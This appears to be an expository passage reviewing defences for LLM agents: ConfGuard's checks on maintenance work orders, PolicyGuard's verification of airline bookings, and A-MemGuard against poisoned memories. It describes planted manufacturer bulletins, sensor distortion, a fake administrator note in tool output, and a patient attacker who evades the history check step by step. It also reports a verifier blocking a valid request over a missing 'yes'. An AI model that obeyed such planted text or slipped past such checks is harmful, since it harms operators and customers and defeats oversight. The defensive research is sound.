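To set the margin $q$, the researchers ran the network on engines whose remaining life they knew and chose a value large enough to cover 90% of its errors, which was 27.89 cycles for the main dataset. The interval then contains the true remaining life at least 90% of the time, as long as new readings resemble those used to set the margin. A sensor attack distorts the readings, so the guarantee no longer holds, and ConfGuard doesn't rely on it in that case.

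A fixed rule turns the interval into a decision:

- If the top of the interval is below 25 cycles, the machine needs urgent maintenance.
- If the bottom is above 60 cycles, it needs no action.
- Otherwise, someone should inspect it.

The decision check compares this result with the urgency in the planner's work order and rejects the order if they differ. The planner gets one chance to correct the order before the case goes to a person.

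Suppose the network predicts 70 more cycles for an engine, so the interval runs from 42.1 to 97.9. An attacker has planted a fake manufacturer's bulletin in the manuals that calls for replacing the engine immediately. The planner relies on the bulletin and writes an urgent maintenance work order, in which it correctly reports the predicted life as 70 cycles.

A check on the reported value would pass this order, because 70 lies between 42.1 and 97.9. The decision check rejects it because the order is for an urgent repair, while the rule requires an inspection when the top of the interval is at least 25 and the bottom is at most 60. The value check misses the attack because the attacker did not need to falsify the number.

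The published rule is probably not exactly the one the researchers ran. With a margin of 27.89, the top of the interval falls below 25 only if the network predicts a negative remaining life. Other passages in the paper are consistent with a rule that triggers urgent maintenance when the bottom of the interval is below 25. Both versions lead to an inspection in the example.

### Why false readings pass the decision check

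Proposition 3 in the paper sets out what the decision check can detect. Let $r(x)$ be the decision that the rule derives from the true readings $x$, and let $x'$ be the readings after an attacker has distorted them. Then:

$$\text{false text:}\quad \text{planner's decision} \neq r(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{reject}$$

$$\text{false readings:}\quad \text{planner's decision} = r(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{approve}$$

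Text in a manual never reaches the network that predicts remaining life, so it can't change the predicted interval. If the text changes the planner's decision, that decision no longer matches the rule's, and the check rejects the order. But distorted readings do change the interval. The planner and the rule both use the false interval, so they produce the same wrong decision.

Suppose an engine has 20 cycles left and an attacker raises the prediction to 100. The interval becomes 72.1 to 127.9, and the rule calls for no action. A planner that also decides on no action passes the check, while a more cautious planner that asks for an inspection fails it.

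Arunkumar and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, as the planner. Each figure in the table comes from 300 queries about the simulated engines after they had begun to show wear. The sensor attack adds the same distortion to every set of readings, which lowers the predicted life and triggers unnecessary repairs. The sensor check, ConfGuard's other component, tests whether the prediction is changing in a physically possible way. The provenance monitor, a separate system, tracks whether values came from retrieved text.

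| Defence | Attack success, false text | Attack success, false readings | Attack success, both | Legitimate decisions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated in the planner's prompt | 29% | 54% | 67% | – |
| Provenance monitor | 29% | 54% | 67% | 0% |
| Decision check only | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| Sensor check only | 26% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Both ConfGuard checks | 0% | 12% | 12% | 8% |

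The decision check raised the sensor attack's success rate from 54% to 88%. Without the check, the planner responded to 102 of the 300 false predictions by requesting an inspection, which happened to be safe. The check rejected those responses because the false interval called for urgent maintenance, and the planner complied on its second attempt. A plan check that enforces a rule on false data can therefore override a planner's safe response.

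The researchers define a successful text attack as one that changes the urgency from what the true readings warrant. The check rejects exactly those changes, so, as they point out, the 0% success rate for false text shows that the software worked as designed, not that it withstood attacks that might have beaten it. The design is still useful because it also corrects the planner's own mistakes. Without an attack, Qwen3-14B departed from the rule in 41% of its first answers, and the retry corrected all of them.

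In the combined attack, planted text attributed the strange readings to an instrument fault. This misled the planner more often than false readings alone, but it did not affect ConfGuard, because neither of its checks uses the manuals as evidence.

### A prediction tested against the machine's past

The sensor check has no second set of sensors to compare the readings with, so it uses the machine's history. Remaining life can't rise unless someone repairs the machine, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard keeps the last 30 predictions it accepted, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each, and takes the median. If the new prediction is too far below that figure, or has risen above what the history allows, ConfGuard sends the case to a person before it reaches the planner.

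The check needs a tolerance because genuine predictions also fluctuate. In the main configuration, it allows a prediction to be up to about 20 cycles below the expected value. If earlier predictions imply that an engine should now have 70 cycles left, a prediction of 55 passes, but a prediction of 20 triggers the check.

The researchers set the tolerance so that, on average, the check sends at most 5% of an untampered engine's cases to a person. They prove that this limit holds for new engines whose whole histories resemble those of the engines used for calibration, and the method needs at least 19 calibration engines. The limit is an average, so the check can send a much larger share of an individual engine's cases for review.

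They also prove that a false prediction that passes the check can differ from the honest one by at most the tolerance plus whatever room the honest prediction had left. A standard statistical detector, which flags readings far from the normal pattern, offers no such limit. It stopped the fixed distortion completely, but when the attacker knew its threshold and adjusted the distortion to stay below it, 50.4% of the attempts on healthy engines led to an unnecessary urgent repair, compared with 4.6% for the sensor check.

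The 4.6% comes from a calculation on all 10,196 cases in the main test set, with a formula in place of the language-model planner. It assumes an attacker who knows the thresholds, can move a prediction by up to 65 cycles, and gets one attempt against an accurate history. If the check had only required predictions to stay in a fixed range, the same attacker could have forced unnecessary repairs in 52.9% of cases on healthy engines and hidden an approaching failure in 15.1% of cases on engines close to failing. The sensor check reduced the rate of hidden failures to zero.

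On those 10,196 cases, the sensor check sent 2.7% of the untampered ones to a person. The rate in the planner experiment was higher, at 8%, because its queries came from worn engines, for which predictions are noisier. An operator whose machines are mostly worn should expect a rate closer to 8%.

Results on other data were weaker. On simulated engines with six operating conditions, the attacker could still hide 9.9% of approaching failures, down from 80.8% with the fixed range. On data from a real metro train's air-production unit, the attacker could hide 18.3%, down from 50.0%, and the check sent 7.5% of untampered cases to a person. The metro dataset contained only two failures, too few for the guarantee to apply.

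### A patient attacker and the rest of the work order

The history protects the machine only while the recorded predictions are accurate. Every prediction that passes becomes part of the history, including a false one within the tolerance. An attacker can therefore lower the prediction a little at a time, and the values in the history will fall with it. The trend test on power grids had the same weakness.

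Arunkumar and colleagues modelled an attacker who starts when wear first shows and plans each step to stay within the check's tolerance. This attacker forced unnecessary repairs in 63.8% of cases on healthy engines, and the check never raised an alarm before the first harmful decision. The modelled attacker probably has more control than a real one would, so 63.8% is an upper bound. Attackers who distorted the readings without regard for the check set off an alarm on every engine before doing any harm.

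The check slows a patient attacker down. If an engine is predicted to last 125 cycles, the attacker needs at least four steps to lower the prediction to the threshold for urgent maintenance, and those steps leave a steady decline that an operator could look for. But the check gave no protection when the patient attacker tried to hide an approaching failure. That attack worked in 22.1% of cases with or without the check, and it didn't work more often because this network's predictions were hard to push upwards. The paper puts the cost of a missed failure at $50,000 and that of an unnecessary repair at $200.

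An attacker who controls the sensors from the monitor's first day of use wouldn't need to be patient. The monitor has no history at that point, so it has almost nothing to compare the first prediction with. If that prediction is false and later ones fall by one with each cycle, the whole record will be self-consistent but wrong.

ConfGuard's rule also covers only urgency, which leaves most of the work order unchecked, including the planner's choice of parts, technician qualifications and date. In one test, planted text was designed to change one of those fields without affecting the urgency. The attack succeeded 18% of the time without ConfGuard and 16% with it. Adding the provenance monitor reduced this to zero, because it could trace the false part number to retrieved text, but 24% of those queries then went to a person. The provenance monitor had no effect on attacks that used false sensor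 readings, so protecting against both attacks requires both kinds of defence.

### Claims checked against the conversation

An office approval can often be checked against a record of what people said and did, though not against the laws of physics. Suppose an airline requires its agent to get a customer's explicit consent before changing a booking. The request to the booking system looks the same whether or not the customer consented, but the transcript of the conversation shows whether they did.

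*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a language model between the agent and the booking system. Before any action that changes a record, this verifier reads the whole conversation, the airline's policy and a checklist of requirements. It marks each requirement met or not met, then approves the action or blocks it and explains what is missing. Its instructions include a rule to trust only values that tool results confirm, not the customer's claims.

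The researchers classified 43 requirements in the airline's policy and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. They also tested a version of the verifier that received only the tool calls and their results. With this version, the agent completed none of 104 runs of tasks that required a change to a booking, compared with 26% when an otherwise identical verifier also received the conversation.

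The main test used 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. The table shows the share of tasks that agents got right on all four attempts. The verifier was the same model as the agent in each case.

| Agent | Without PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% |

Nearly all the improvement came from 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the customer's request. With PolicyGuard, all three agents got these right on every attempt. Results barely changed on the other 26 tasks, where the agent had to act.

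These customers made improper requests but told no planned lies. In a further test, Kang and colleagues added false claims to the 24 refusal tasks, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. Each cell gives the number of tasks the agent got right on all four attempts.

| False claim | Without PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 |
| A supervisor approved the request by phone | 18 | 21 |
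| The customer completed the required steps earlier in the session | 17 | 23 |
| An administrator pre-approved the account, according to a note in a tool's output | 16 | 22 |

The claim about earlier steps is the clearest case of a false precondition. The customer insists on having already proved their identity, declined insurance and confirmed the change. The transcript is independent evidence because the customer can't edit it, and it contains none of these steps.

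The transcript can't show, however, whether the phone call took place. The verifier blocks the action because no tool result supports the claim, and it would do the same if the supervisor really had called. The test can't measure the harm from blocking the action in that case, because the correct answer in all 24 tasks was to refuse.

The note in the tool's output is a more serious threat because the verifier is instructed to trust tool results. A change reached the booking system in 2 of 96 runs with PolicyGuard and 11 of 96 without it, and the note did not directly cause either of the 2. Kang and colleagues caution that this resistance applies only to the wording they tried. The note was also conspicuous, whereas a booking time moved forward by three hours would have looked like any other tool result, and the verifier's instructions would have led it to accept the false time.

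The verifier sometimes accepted an agent's claims when it should have checked them against a record. In the main test, it approved a payment based on one agent's claim that a gift card held $200, enough to cover a $192 fare difference. The booking system rejected the payment because the card didn't hold enough money. In another case, the verifier accepted an agent's claim that a flight existed on a certain date, but the booking system found no such flight. Neither error caused harm, because the booking system checked the requests against its own data. Nothing would have stopped an action based on a false claim that no database tested.

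PolicyGuard also blocked some valid requests. One customer confirmed the changes and the payment and asked the agent to go ahead, but the verifier blocked the request because the customer hadn't replied with the single word "yes". Gemini 2.5 Pro completed that task on all four attempts without PolicyGuard, and on one of four with it.

### Memories compared with one another

An agent can use its other memories as a second source when one of them is false. A-MemGuard, a defence that Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, retrieves several memories related to a task and works out the reasoning each would lead to. It discards any memory whose reasoning departs from the consensus. It also keeps a list of bad reasoning patterns it has already found, so that they don't influence later decisions.

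Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026), in *$S^3$*, tested A-MemGuard independently on a simulated household agent. They planted a memory that contained a hazardous request, such as putting a credit card in a microwave, and a plan for carrying it out. Without a defence, the agent carried out the hazardous part every time. When they converted A-MemGuard into instructions for a separate guard model, the agent never carried out the hazardous part and completed the harmless part of every task. In a comparison on single memories, the original A-MemGuard blocked 98.5% of the hazardous ones and the converted version blocked 99.3%, and neither blocked any harmless ones.

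This is strong evidence that the method can remove dangerous plans from memory, but much weaker evidence that it can remove false facts. A plan to microwave a credit card stands out among ordinary household memories. It is also obviously dangerous, so a defence that only checked a list of forbidden actions, without comparing memories, reduced the attack success rate to zero as well. A memory that describes the hot pan as cold would have been a harder test.

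A-MemGuard made little difference to the five other risks in the study. When the attacker placed the hazardous request in the user's prompt, for example, the agent still carried it out every time. Xiao and colleagues use results like this to argue for separate defences at each stage of an agent's work.

Comparison by consensus also assumes that most of the retrieved memories are genuine. If an agent retrieves five notes about refund approvals, one written by an attacker may stand out, but if the attacker wrote three, the two genuine notes depart from the consensus. The same person can often write several memories as easily as one, so the number of memories that agree is poor evidence unless they came from different sources. An agent may also have only one note on a subject and nothing to compare it with, as with the false WiFi policy that agents stored from a network document.

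### When a second source is independent

In all of these tests, the second source helped when the attacker couldn't alter it and it would have looked different if the recorded state had been true. The transcript meets both conditions against a customer who lies about earlier steps. In the power-grid example, the protected meter for the total met only the first. The theorem about protecting enough meters states both conditions exactly for a linear system. There is no equivalent theorem for offices and workshops, so someone has to check both conditions for each action and each kind of attacker.

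As with the tank's gauges, a source's independence depends on who can alter it or anything it relies on. ConfGuard's prediction interval relies entirely on the sensors, not on the manuals. For the same reason, Arunkumar and colleagues assume that no attacker can reach the prediction network, calibration data, thresholds or checking software, and they want these kept apart from the agent. A trusted index of identifiers needs the same kind of separation.

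A system's own log of its actions is often a good second source, because text from outside doesn't change what the system did. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) put forged receipts and audit logs that falsely reported harmful actions into tool outputs. A judge that relied on the agent's actual tool calls accepted none of the 10 forgeries.

Sources can also lose their independence after a system goes into service. A company might connect its maintenance manuals and its sensor archive to the same document server, so that one stolen password gives access to both. The checks would still run and agree with each other, and their output would not show that the comparison had become worthless.

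### Old evidence and slow evidence

A second source can be accurate when the check reads it but out of date by the time the plan runs. Suppose the tank from the earlier example has a protected gauge that correctly reads 250 litres, so the check approves an addition of 700 litres. If a delivery of 200 litres arrives before the valve opens, the tank will overflow by 150 litres.

Xiao and colleagues describe this gap between checking and acting as an open problem for their system. They suggest tying each approval to a particular version of the state, checking again just before the action, or carrying out the check and the action as a single step. A database can do the last by locking a record. A tank has no equivalent lock, but the site could prevent lorries from unloading into it by closing the inlet until the addition is complete.

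ConfGuard's results show that a reference the attacker can't alter helps only if someone refreshes it often enough. To stop a patient attacker from dragging the history down, ConfGuard tested updating it only when someone inspected the engine. The attacker succeeded 63.8% of the time with no inspections, 48.0% with an inspection every 25 cycles, and 65.5% with one every 50 cycles. At the longer interval, the older reference no longer tracked the engine closely, so the check had to accept a wider range of predictions.

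Fetching evidence also takes time. ConfGuard's checks are simple arithmetic and take about a tenth of a millisecond, compared with about 23 seconds for the planner's own response. PolicyGuard calls a language model for each check, which lengthened the average airline task by 13 to 45 seconds, depending on the model, and cost 0.7 to 1.6 cents per task. A smaller verifier almost eliminated the delay for GPT-5.4 but halved the improvement, from 12 percentage points to 6. A 13-second delay is acceptable for a refund but not for a robot about to cross a person's path, so the robot's second source has to be a sensor that it can read at once.

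### The price of asking a person

ConfGuard hands a decision to a person when its sensor check raises an alarm or the planner's second attempt fails. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate the cost of these reviews, which they note is unusual in this field. They assume each review takes a maintenance planner half an hour at $90 an hour, or $45. Escalating 2.7% of 1,000 legitimate decisions would therefore take 13.5 hours of review time, and escalating 8% would take 40 hours.

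The expense is easy to justify when attacks are common. Under the combined attack on text and sensors, the average cost per decision, including missed failures and unnecessary repairs, was $55 with ConfGuard and $587 with only the rule in the prompt. Those figures apply only if every decision is under attack, which would be very unusual in a real plant.

Sending more cases to people did little to stop the patient attacker. In a version of the sensor check that kept only five past predictions, tightening the tolerance raised the share of legitimate cases sent to a person from 3.0% to 16.5%, but reduced the attacker's success rate only from 86.8% to 77.5%. The reduction was small because a tighter tolerance makes each of the attacker's steps smaller but doesn't limit how many the attacker can take.

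An attacker can also overload the people who review flagged cases. When the researchers distorted the readings so that they always set off the sensor check, 96.1% of cases went to a person. At that rate, 1,000 decisions would need about 480 hours of review, and the agent would do almost no useful work. The attack is easy to notice, because a sudden jump in reviews across all machines suggests tampering. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest an alarm for such jumps and a limit on reviews per machine, but they tested neither. A limit would also need a rule for the cases above it, because if the system let them through without review, an attacker could use up the limit and then send false readings unchecked.

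In a half-hour review that costs $45, someone looks at the case but may not inspect the engine. The review adds independent evidence only if the reviewer goes to the engine, uses a separate instrument or calls someone who has seen it, and that may cost far more than $45.

### Facts that only one person knows

Some facts have no second source. The airline's policy in the PolicyGuard tests lets a customer with travel insurance cancel if the insurance covers their reason. The agent has to ask for the reason, and the verifier can confirm from the transcript that the agent asked and the customer answered. But if the insurance covers illness and the customer says they are ill, no booking record or flight database shows whether this is true.

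The airline could require a medical certificate as a second source of evidence. The customer might forge that too, so somebody would have to confirm it with the clinic, and customers who really are ill would have to wait. Without a certificate, honest and dishonest customers can look identical to the agent, so the airline can't avoid both refusing honest customers and approving dishonest ones. It can still limit what customers gain by lying, for example by offering credit towards another flight instead of cash.
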